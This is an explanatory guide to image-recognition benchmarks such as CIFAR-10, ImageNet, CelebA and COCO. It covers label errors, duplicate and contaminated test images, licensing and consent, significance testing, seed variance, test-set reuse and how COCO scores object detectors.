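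COCO is the dataset to use for questions about where objects are, how many there are or which of them appear together. It is also suited to testing whether a captioning system mentions objects that aren't there, as long as the test is limited to COCO's 80 categories. Places is the dataset to use for judgements about a whole scene, and Places365 is the preferable version unless the aim is to compare with older results on Places205.

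Testing whether a model can reject unfamiliar images takes two datasets, one to train on and one to reject, and the choice of the second largely determines how hard the test is. A model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 should easily reject the house numbers in SVHN because they look nothing like its training images. CIFAR-100 is much harder to reject because its images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's and went through the same screening. Its wolves resemble CIFAR-10's dogs, and its buses resemble the trucks. A method that passes only the SVHN test may have learned to detect a change in image style.

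The choice of dataset for studying machine unlearning depends on what the model is meant to forget. CIFAR-10 is enough for removing a whole class or a random selection of images. Removing one person's data requires labels that link images to people, and CelebA is the only one of these datasets that has them.

CelebA is also the usual choice for comparing error rates between groups of people, but only for groups that its labels define. Researchers can use it to test whether a model makes more mistakes on older men than on young women, although the age labels depend on the labellers' judgement of who was young. Comparing error rates by race requires adding new labels.

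None of these datasets contains the right pictures for work on chest X-rays, factory parts or roads at night. Testing on one of the datasets can help in choosing a method, but measuring how well the method works on such images requires a test set of the same kind of image.

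## Checking for wrong labels, duplicate images and permission to use the data

A dataset that suits the question can still have wrong labels or test images that also appear in a model's training data, and its terms may forbid the planned use. Wrong labels and duplicates change what a score means, so it is worth checking for them before comparing methods. Other people have already done much of this checking for the popular datasets.

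### Finding suspect labels

Checking 10,000 labels by eye is slow, and people soon lose concentration because nearly all the labels are right. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that uses a classifier to pick out the images people should check first.

The classifier must not be trained on the images it checks, because it may memorise their wrong labels. The usual solution is cross-validation, which splits the images into, for example, five parts, trains a classifier on four and uses it to predict the classes of images in the fifth. This is repeated with each part held out in turn, so every image gets a predicted probability for each class.

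Each class then gets its own threshold. For class j, it is the average probability of j over all the images labelled j, a set written here as Xⱼ:

tⱼ = (1/|Xⱼ|) Σ p(j; x), summed over the images x in Xⱼ

An image labelled i counts as a probable j if its probability for j reaches the threshold tⱼ. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts only towards the most probable of those classes. Suppose the threshold for frogs is 0.80, and an image labelled "cat" has a probability of 0.85 for frog and 0.10 for cat. It counts as a probable frog. Separate thresholds are fairer than a single one because a classifier may be less sure of cats in general than of ships.

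The counts, scaled to match the number of images with each label, form a table of given labels against probable ones. The estimated error rate is the share of images off the table's diagonal, where the two labels differ. If the rate is 2% for 10,000 images, the method flags the 200 images with the lowest margins. An image's margin is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The frog's margin is 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75, so it would be near the top of the list.

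People still have to check the flagged images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known datasets and showed the flagged examples to five Mechanical Turk workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. On CIFAR-10, the workers confirmed label errors in only 54 of the 275 flagged test images, so about four in five were false alarms.

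Confident learning also misses errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the CIFAR-10 errors that confident learning finds and those that people recognise. On ImageNet, experts working with Northcutt and colleagues found fault with 41% of the flagged images they reviewed and 16% of the unflagged ones. The method is good for deciding which images to check first, but a short list of flagged images does not show that the rest are correctly labelled.

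### How many labels are wrong

The 54 confirmed errors in CIFAR-10 are 0.54% of its test set. Most workers agreed on a different label in only 18 cases. They reached no majority in 32 and thought neither label fitted in the other four, so many of these images may be too unclear to label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a dataset with about 50 human votes per CIFAR-10 test image and found that the most common vote differs from the official label for 0.8% of the images.

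ImageNet has a much higher share of wrong labels, but estimates vary widely. The Mechanical Turk workers confirmed 2,916 errors among its 50,000 validation images, or 5.83%. Northcutt and colleagues' estimate rises to nearly 20% when it includes the errors that experts found among unflagged images. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set and draw a box around every object they noticed at first sight. The researchers estimate that about 12% of the labels are wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

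Much of the gap between 12% and 20% comes from pictures with several objects. The higher estimate counts an image as an error if the official label and the classifier's suggestion both fit, whereas the newer count treats a label as correct if it matches any object in the picture. Excluding the images with two fitting labels lowers the experts' estimate to about 9%.

| Test images | Check | Labels judged wrong | Source |
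|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Flagged images, five workers each | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Flagged images, five workers each | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | About 50 votes on every image | 0.8% | Guo |
| CIFAR-100 | Flagged images, five workers each | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation | Flagged images, five workers each | 5.83% | Northcutt and colleagues |
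| ImageNet validation | The same, plus expert review of a sample | Nearly 20% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet validation | Complete relabelling | About 12% | Volkov and colleagues |

Wrong labels rarely change which model comes first. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the ImageNet labels they could and removed the unclear images, the ranking of 34 models stayed much the same. But when they scored the models only on the 1,428 images with corrected labels, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved NASNet-large from first to 29th and ResNet-18 from last to first. The stronger models had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. The comparison may favour some networks, however, because they used a ResNet-50 to propose the corrections.

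On a dataset with more errors, this effect could change which model scores highest. ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if images with correctable errors made up 9% of the test set instead of the actual 2.9%. The researchers report a similar reversal between two networks on CIFAR-10, but it depends on 18 images, of which one network classified 12 correctly and the other 7.

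Label errors can also distort comparisons between types of model. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on ImageNet and by 5–6% for large language models that accept images. Part of the rise came from more generous scoring, since a model could now name any of the labelled objects. Researchers usually still use the original 2012 labels, so their comparisons of the two types probably understate the language models' accuracy.

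### What a rise from 99.3% to 99.5% can mean

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images and 0.5% of its labels, or 50, are wrong. A new method raises accuracy from 99.3% to 99.5%, which cuts the number of answers counted as errors from 70 to 50. A model that recognised every object would also score 99.5%, because its correct answers for the 50 mislabelled images would be counted as errors. The new model may therefore be perfect or no better than the old one.

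Let g be the number of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong, and a the number of the 50 wrong labels that it reproduces. The model's measured error count is then g + (50 − a). If the model is right about the other mislabelled images, it actually makes g + a mistakes.

| Model | g | a | Errors counted | Accuracy | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 35 | 15 | 70 | 99.3% | 50 |
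| New, if it recognises objects better | 15 | 15 | 50 | 99.5% | 30 |
| New, if it also copies more wrong labels | 25 | 25 | 50 | 99.5% | 50 |

In the last row, the new model makes ten fewer mistakes on well-labelled images and ten more on the others, so none of the measured gain in accuracy is real. These values of a are realistic, since the networks tested by Northcutt and colleagues reproduced between 5 and 10 of the 18 correctable wrong labels in CIFAR-10.

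The two cases are easy to tell apart by looking at the images. One model can be right and the other wrong on at most 120 images, and a person can check those in an hour or two, preferably without seeing the official label or which model gave which answer. Many of the labels may be wrong, because label errors are more common among images that good models miss. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found that 61% of the images they all missed had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% overall.

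### CelebA's attributes and COCO's outlines

CelebA's creators never said how the labelling company chose its labels or how accurate they were. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the pictures for all 40 attributes. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 attributes. They disagreed on eyeglasses in three pictures, on "attractive" in 377 and on high cheekbones in 512, so their agreement on cheekbones was no better than chance.

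The official labels in CelebA are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of pictures that show the same shot of a face, usually edited differently. The two pictures have different labels for "pointy nose" in 860 of the pairs and for "male" in 12.

Even when people agree about an attribute, the official label may be wrong. For each of the 12 consistent attributes, the researchers settled on a correct answer for at least 500 pictures labelled "yes" and at least 500 labelled "no". The error rates for the two labels were very different. Of the people labelled bald, 43% were not, while fewer than 1% of those labelled not bald were bald. For "Male", 4.2% of the "yes" labels and 0.2% of the "no" labels were wrong. For necklaces, 56% of the "yes" labels were wrong, perhaps because the company saw whole photographs while the checkers saw only cropped faces. The aligned pictures are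 also cropped, so their labels may describe something outside the picture. In an earlier, smaller check, *MAAD-Face* (2020) put the accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85% across all attributes.

For "mouth slightly open", 20.9% of the "no" labels and 1.6% of the "yes" labels were wrong (the paper's abstract swaps the two). Wu and colleagues corrected this attribute throughout the dataset, partly by hand and partly with classifiers, and trained four networks. Networks trained on the original labels scored about 94% on the original test labels but only 85–86% on the corrected ones. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels scored over 95%. A published score of 94% for this attribute therefore measures agreement with the labelling company's labels, many of which were wrong.

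CelebA's identity numbers also need checking, particularly for experiments on removing one person's data from a model. A version with cleaned identities has about 5,000 fewer pictures than the original, and Wu and colleagues still found a few errors when they checked 100 of the people in it.

COCO's weakness is its outlines. Workers drew them by clicking points around each object, so the shapes have straight edges and no holes. The outline of a pair of scissors, for example, includes the gaps in the handles. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) inspected thousands of outlines for *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* and also found objects that workers had missed and several bananas outlined as one. The validation set had 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines, often with different labels, such as "chair" and "couch" for the same armchair.

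Researchers made a corrected version of COCO called COCO-ReM. They used the Segment Anything Model, a program that traces objects from a few hints, to redraw the outlines. They also added objects from LVIS, a more thorough set of labels for COCO's images. They then checked the validation set by hand. That set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689. The training set went through only the automatic steps.

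All fifty detectors that Singh and colleagues tested scored higher on the corrected outlines, the best of them by 7.7 points. A predicted outline counts as a match if it overlaps the official one by a set amount, and the usual score averages results for overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. The corrections hardly changed scores at 50% but raised them a lot from 75% upwards, where a precise prediction can fail to match a coarse official outline.

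Correcting COCO's outlines also changed how the models ranked. Detectors that trace sharper edges, such as Mask2Former, overtook others that had scored higher on the original data. Redrawing the outlines with one tracing program may favour models that draw in a similar style, although the sharper outlines look better to people. The original labels are adequate for finding roughly where objects are, but a claim about precise outlines should include a score on the corrected COCO-ReM. Corrected labels also matter for questions about which objects a picture contains.

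### Near-copies in the training and test sets

If a test image also appears in the training set, a model can classify it correctly from memory. Krizhevsky's team removed the duplicates they found in CIFAR-10, but the same photograph can appear on the web in several versions with different colours or cropping. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for such copies.

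They first trained a small network on the training set and recorded its internal description of every image, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Because the training included shifted and mirrored images, small edits changed the description fairly little. They then matched each test image to the training image with the closest description. One person reviewed the pairs, starting with the closest, and sorted them into exact duplicates, near-duplicates from the same shot, very similar images, and different images. The review stopped after 20 pairs in a row contained different images.

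In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one within the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. In CIFAR-100, the numbers were 891 and 104, or about 10%. Most were near-duplicates. Recht and colleagues had mentioned 8% for CIFAR-10, so the total depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates.

ResNet-110, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, classified all the CIFAR-10 duplicates correctly, while its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of the duplicates and 26.1% of the whole test set.

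Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images to make cleaned test sets called ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The average accuracy of six networks dropped by 0.41 percentage points on ciFAIR-10 and by 2.73 points on ciFAIR-100. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 96.44% to 96.05%. The 9–14% drop in accuracy reported in their abstract is roughly the relative increase in the number of errors.

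Memorisation explains only part of the drop in accuracy on ciFAIR-10. Replacing 325 test images raised ResNet-110's error rate from 5.26% to 5.77%, which is 51 more errors. It therefore got about 16% of the replacements wrong, three times its usual rate, so they must be harder than the images that stayed. Leaving out the 286 images with copies in the training set would have raised its error rate to only about 5.4%.

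The networks ranked in the same order on both versions of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two networks that had differed by a single test image swapped places. Duplicates have therefore inflated scores without misleading researchers much about which network is better. They matter more in studies of memorisation or unlearning, where an image the model is meant to forget may have a copy among the images it is meant to retain. The researchers published their list of duplicates, so removing them takes a few lines of code.

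### Overlap with the data behind large models

Many current models first train on huge collections of pictures and text from the web, a stage called pretraining. The standard test sets are also on the web, so pretraining data may include test images even if researchers keep the official training and test sets separate. For instance, COCO's photographs came from Flickr, where a program gathering training data could pick up the originals along with their titles and tags.

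If the pretraining data are public, researchers can search them for copies of test images much as they would search for duplicates within CIFAR. They shrink the web pictures to the size of the test images and find the nearest web picture to each test image. They then inspect a sample of pairs at different distances and set a threshold below which nearly all pairs are real copies. Comparing raw pixels takes little compute and finds plain copies, while comparing features from a neural network also finds cropped and recoloured ones. Finally, researchers score the model with and without the overlapping images. The same search can show whether an image generator copies its training pictures.

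*Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) shows why the threshold needs a human check. Its method trains on Tiny Images as well as CIFAR, so copies of the CIFAR test images had to be removed first. An earlier definition of a near-duplicate matched nearly 14 million pictures to the 10,000 test images, but almost none of them were true copies. A stricter search, with a visual check, removed about 24,000 copies of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 copies of CIFAR-100 test images. That is an average of more than two copies per CIFAR-10 test image, so a web collection can contain several copies of the same image from a popular dataset.

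Companies often keep their pretraining data secret, so nobody outside can run this search. A high score on an old public test set is then weak evidence of recognition, because memorized images could account for some of the score. The best remedy is to test the model on a small set of unpublished photographs taken after its training data were gathered.

### Permission to use the pictures

A public download link does not give permission to use the data. Tiny Images was collected through automatic searches, and nobody had looked through all the results. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 after an audit by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels, as well as offensive pictures. They asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) lists pornographic images of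 women, published without their consent, among the audit's findings across several datasets.

CIFAR-10 stayed in use, probably because it has its own labels for ten harmless classes, none of them people, and students had looked at every picture. Another likely reason is that thousands of published results depend on it. But its pictures came from the same automatic searches, which included no step for asking the photographers' permission. Permission is a more awkward question for CIFAR-100, which has classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women.

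Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove it from circulation. *Out-distribution aware Self-training* used Tiny Images and appeared in December 2020, months after that dataset was withdrawn. According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* in Communications of the ACM, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb, a collection of photographs of 100,000 people, after a newspaper investigation in 2019, yet a conference workshop used a reduced version almost six months later. ImageNet's team considered it nearly impossible to withdraw such a widely used dataset and blurred people's faces in the images instead.

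CelebA's official terms allow only non-commercial research and forbid passing the pictures on to other organisations. According to the same page, the images come from the internet and the university does not own them. Places limits its images to non-commercial research and teaching. COCO's labels are free for any use, including commercial use, with credit, but the photographs still belong to the people who took them. Each image's record names the licence its photographer chose, and some of these licences exclude commercial use. Terms change and unofficial copies often omit them, so it is sensible to save the official version on the day of the download.

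A photographer's licence to use a picture doesn't show that the people in it agreed to that use. Paullada and colleagues describe objections to face datasets built from personal Flickr photos without the subjects' knowledge. Similarly, posing for photographers at a film premiere doesn't mean that a celebrity in CelebA consented to have a stranger label them "chubby" or a company test face recognition on them. Restricting a dataset to research limits the harm but doesn't replace the subjects' consent.

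Sony AI built FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, from photographs of people who agreed to this use. Released in November 2025, it has about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from some 80 countries and territories. The participants were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. They also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so researchers can test whether a model makes more errors for some groups without relying on labellers to guess who is "young" or "male".

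Getting consent on these terms makes every picture expensive, because someone has to find, inform and pay the person in it and keep a record so that they can withdraw. FHIBE has about a twentieth as many pictures as CelebA, which is enough to test a face model but far too few to train one from scratch. Its contents will change if people withdraw, so anyone reporting a score should name the version they used. The cost of more careful collection could leave dataset-making to the richest institutions, according to Communications of the ACM.

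## Running and reading a recognition test

To run a recognition test, researchers train a classifier and report the share of test images it labels correctly. The published accuracy depends partly on how thoroughly they tuned the network, which extra pictures it learned from and whether they reported a typical run or their best one. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a method that scores 95.4% is better than one that scores 95.0%.

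### Running the test

CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, so the first step is to make one. Setting aside 500 of the 5,000 training images in each class gives 5,000 images for comparing settings and leaves 45,000 for training. Near-copies of the validation images should be removed from the training images.

These settings, often called hyperparameters, include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero) and the number of epochs, or passes through the training images. The researcher trains a network with each combination, scores it on the validation images and keeps the best one.

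Any older method in the comparison needs as much tuning as the new one, which can otherwise seem better simply because its inventors spent longer on it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, cite an earlier experiment in which an ordinary baseline beat several specialised methods after researchers tuned just its learning rate, weight decay and batch size (the number of images per training step).

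Once the settings are fixed, the researcher trains the final networks with at least five different seeds. The validation images can go back into the training set at this point, as long as every method is trained on them. The researcher then runs each finished network on the test set once. A common mistake is to check test accuracy after every epoch and report the highest value, which amounts to using the test set to choose the number of epochs.

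Widely copied code encourages researchers to choose a model using its test images. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the official PyTorch example for ImageNet scores the network on the validation images after every epoch and keeps the best version. Researchers usually report their final ImageNet accuracy on those same images.

Researchers should report the number of runs, the average and spread of the results, and how many settings they tried. They should also mention any averaging over shifted or mirrored copies of the test images, and any extra data, such as SVHN's "extra" set. Pretraining matters most, because a network that has already learned from millions of other pictures has a large advantage over one that starts from random weights and trains only on CIFAR-10.

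### The margin of error

A test set is a sample, and another 10,000 images of the same kind would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 95% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, giving a margin of ±0.43 points. With 2,000 test images and the same accuracy, the margin would be ±0.96 points.

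Suppose one model scores 95.0% and another 95.4%. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.30 points. The 0.4-point gap would then be 1.3 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

But the errors are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. An image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A better comparison looks at each image separately:

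| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 9,390 | 110 |
| First model wrong | 150 | 350 |

The 9,740 images that both models got right or both got wrong can't show which is better. That leaves 260. If the models were equally good, each would be the only one right on about half of these. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the split is from even:

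(150 − 110)² / (150 + 110) = 6.15

The corresponding p-value is about 0.013, so equally good models would produce a split this uneven about 1.3% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the second model is better on images of this kind, even though the two accuracies looked indistinguishable. The calculation requires both models' answers to every test image, which is a good reason to publish the answers along with the accuracy.

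### Random seeds

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but a claim that one training method is better than another also covers the networks each method would have produced with other random seeds.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much the seed alone can change a score. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed gave 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a difference that he says many reviewers would accept as a real improvement.

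Longer training hardly reduced the variation. With 500 seeds and a minute per run, the average accuracy rose to 90.70%, but the standard deviation was still 0.20 points. Picard also fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each, and the best and worst runs of each network differed by about half a point. His CIFAR-10 networks were much less accurate than the best of their time, and he expected more accurate ones to vary somewhat less.

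Researchers can benefit from a lucky seed without looking for one. Each time they change a detail and rerun the program, the random choices change too, and researchers tend to keep changes that raise the score. Picard points out that the main computer vision conferences receive over 10,000 submissions a year, roughly as many as the seeds he tried, and that reviewers favour submissions with high scores.

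Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that seeds that gave high scores on some test images gave almost no advantage on others. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. After 64 epochs, their test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best exceeded 95%. He then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

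The luck comes from images that the method gets right in some runs and wrong in others. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of Jordan's networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would have got both images right, and 21.83% did. Each run is therefore much like a long series of separate coin tosses. Jordan's figures imply that about 420 test images are classified correctly in only one of two runs of the same method, though the total number correct usually differs by only about 20.

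Training many networks and publishing the best therefore raises the score without giving users a better classifier. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but he compared them on a single set of images, so he couldn't tell whether a network was better or just happened to suit those images. Jordan's result has exceptions. After only four epochs of training, networks that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other. Seeds also made a real difference when training was unstable or when the test images came from a different distribution.

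These exceptions help explain why advice on seeds conflicts. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends choosing the seed as carefully as the learning rate, but he is writing about large pretrained language models whose training can be unstable. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he examined used seeds in risky ways, such as running everything with one fixed seed for replicability. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, averaging over seeds is better than choosing one.

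The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain. Suppose two methods average 95.0% and 95.2% over five runs each, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The standard error of the difference is 0.15 × √(2/5), or 0.095 points, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors. That is below the roughly 2.3 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with so few runs. With ten runs each, the same gap is 3.0 standard errors and clearly significant. However, more runs don't remove the uncertainty from the choice of test images, because every network is tested on the same 10,000 images.

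### Choosing settings on the test set

The textbook rule is not to choose settings by their test scores, because the winning settings may just suit those particular images. Fregonara and colleagues measured how much breaking this rule inflates accuracy. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran 30 rounds for each of eight kinds of network. In each round they drew new training, validation and test sets and trained 30 networks with randomly chosen settings, including the seed, for 7,200 networks in all. They then compared the test accuracy of the network that did best on the test set with that of the network that did best on the validation set.

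Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the kind of network. This gain was about half the standard deviation between rounds. In 48.3% of rounds there was no gain, nearly always because the same candidate scored best on both sets. The ranking of the eight kinds of network didn't change.

They conclude that the practice is fairly harmless when everyone does it, and that researchers should admit to it. This is reasonable for a ranking in which all the methods were treated the same way. But many papers claim gains of 0.1 or 0.2 points, and choosing only the new method's settings on the test set could produce a gain of that size even if the method is no better. A validation set prevents this, but leaves a few thousand fewer images for training.

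The experiment also covers only a mild form of test-set reuse, a random search that stopped after 30 tries. A person or program that learns from each score might fit the test set more closely. This kind of experiment also cannot show what happens when thousands of teams build on each other's best results on the same test images for years.

### A new test set for CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues made a second CIFAR-10 test set to study the effects of years of reusing the first one. They traced every picture in the dataset to its search term and took the 25 most common terms in each class, which account for over 95% of the dataset. They then went back to Tiny Images for unused pictures found with the same terms.

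One researcher acted as the student labellers had, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each term and following the original instruction sheet to choose about 9,000 candidates. A second researcher removed any that were unclear or broke the rules, as Krizhevsky's team had done. The group then drew about 2,000 pictures at random, keeping each term, such as "stealth bomber", in its original proportion. They removed near-copies of the old training and test images, and ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete.

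In 2018 they tested 30 classifiers, using published code for all the neural networks, and every one of them did worse on the new images. Common networks that scored about 93% on the old test set scored about 85% on the new one. The order barely changed, and no classifier moved more than four places. A straight line describes the results well, with both accuracies in percent:

new = 1.62 × old − 65.51

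It predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on the old set will score 88.4% on the new one. One network in the study scored 95.0% on the old set and 88.5% on the new one.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published a revised line for 34 classifiers. They had dropped one version of AlexNet and added five networks trained with AutoAugment, an automatic way of choosing how to alter training images. The new line is

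new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

and it turns 95% into 87.9%.

| Classifier | Old test set | New test set | 2018 line | 2019 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.0% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
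| AlexNet with altered training images | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 72.0% |

The two lines differ by half a point at 95%, well within the new test set's margin of error. Both underestimate the best network's accuracy by about two points, so they are a poor guide to accuracies above about 97%.

The fall in accuracy could be due to test-set reuse inflating the old scores, harder new images, or an unlucky new sample. Bad luck can't explain a drop of eight points, because the margin of error on 2,000 images is only one or two points. The other two explanations are difficult to separate.

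The newest networks' gains over older ones were larger on the new images than on the old. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.6 or 1.7 points on the new one. If reuse were the cause, those gains should have shrunk or vanished, since the designers of the newest networks had the longest series of earlier test scores to learn from. As Recht and colleagues admit, the larger gains don't rule out reuse that inflated all the scores by the same amount.

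Another of their checks, too, makes it unlikely that years of tuning had fitted the designs to the 10,000 official test images. They mixed those images into the training set, held out a fifth of the original training images in their place and retrained three of the networks. If the designs had been fitted to the official test images, the networks should have done worse on the replacements. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% in five such trials, compared with 93.6% on the official test set and 84.9% on the new one.

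Other explanations also account for little of the drop in accuracy. Near-copies in the old training and test sets explain less than a point of it. Retuning a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%, and adding half of the new images to its training set helped about as little. Harder images are therefore the most likely cause, but people don't find the new images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the images that most classifiers had missed in each set, and on average did slightly better on the new ones. A network trained to tell old images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

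Small choices in collecting pictures can have this effect on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed only in how many Mechanical Turk workers had to agree that a picture showed the named object. Compared with the original validation images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched their level of agreement and 2.1 points higher on the set of pictures that workers chose most often.

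The new CIFAR-10 images, now known as CIFAR-10.1, are also useful for checking individual results. Fregonara and colleagues found that settings picked on the test set had a small advantage on that set, but on CIFAR-10.1 they did no better than settings picked on the validation set, apart from the usual variation between runs.

Contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provide similar evidence. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard, but scores on hidden data determine the winner. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public rankings predicted the hidden rankings very well, even with thousands of teams.

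One likely reason is that researchers mostly respond to clear new records and ignore small differences, so they learn little about the particular test images. Another is that networks trained in similar ways make similar mistakes, so there are fewer truly different models to choose from than the number of papers suggests.

The first protection is weaker when a benchmark ranks models in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, each with several tasks. In an average of 48.5% of trials, an attacker who saw only new top overall scores took a first place that didn't hold up on fresh data. The average rose to 95.2% when the attacker instead saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attacks were deliberate and used thousands of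 submissions, so they don't show that ordinary research goes wrong this often. But CIFAR-10 has a single accuracy figure, and its good record may not extend to leaderboards with a dozen columns.

A reader can be fairly confident that a network scoring 95% on CIFAR-10 is better than one scoring 93%. The score is a much less reliable forecast of accuracy on other images, because such a network scores six or seven percentage points lower even on new images from the same source, chosen under the same rules.

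### Scoring object detectors on COCO

Accuracy doesn't work for detection, because a photograph may contain any number of objects. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. To decide whether a box is close enough to the official one, COCO uses intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose a predicted box and the true box are both 10 by 10 pixels, and the prediction is 2 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 square pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. COCO applies ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The prediction passes at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and fails at the other six. If the boxes were 100 pixels wide and high, the same shift would leave an overlap of 0.96, which passes at all ten. A two-pixel error therefore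 matters more for a small object in the image, such as a distant pedestrian, than for a large one, such as a nearby bus.

For each category and threshold, the scoring program goes through the detector's boxes from the most to the least confident. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with an object not already matched to an earlier box, so a second box around the same dog is a false alarm. Precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects found so far.

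Suppose the test images contain four dogs, and the detector returns five boxes labelled "dog":

| Boxes counted | Latest box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision summarizes the table in one number. For each level of recall, the program takes the highest precision reached at that level or above. Here the precision is 1.00 for recall up to 0.50, and 0.75 for recall between 0.50 and 0.75. Beyond that it is zero, because the detector never finds the fourth dog. The average over all levels is about 0.69. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over the 80 categories and ten thresholds, usually multiplied by 100. COCO's own tables list it as AP.

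Two detectors can both have a mean average precision of 60 if one finds nearly everything but draws loose boxes and the other draws tight boxes but misses small objects, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that a detector finds 60% of objects. The scores at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75 help to tell such detectors apart, as do COCO's separate scores for small, medium and large objects. Every category counts equally, so toasters, which are rare in COCO, affect the score as much as people do.

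Average precision also combines results across all confidence levels, but anyone using a detector has to choose one level and discard the boxes below it. In the example, accepting the two most confident boxes gives no false alarms but misses half the dogs, while accepting four finds three dogs and gives one false alarm. Somebody choosing a detector for a particular job should ask for precision and recall at the confidence level they plan to use.

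### Which datasets are saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are too close to the highest achievable score to distinguish between methods. Wrong labels put that highest score below 100%. MNIST was nearly saturated in 1998, when the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7%. On SVHN, networks had reached about 99% accuracy by 2018.

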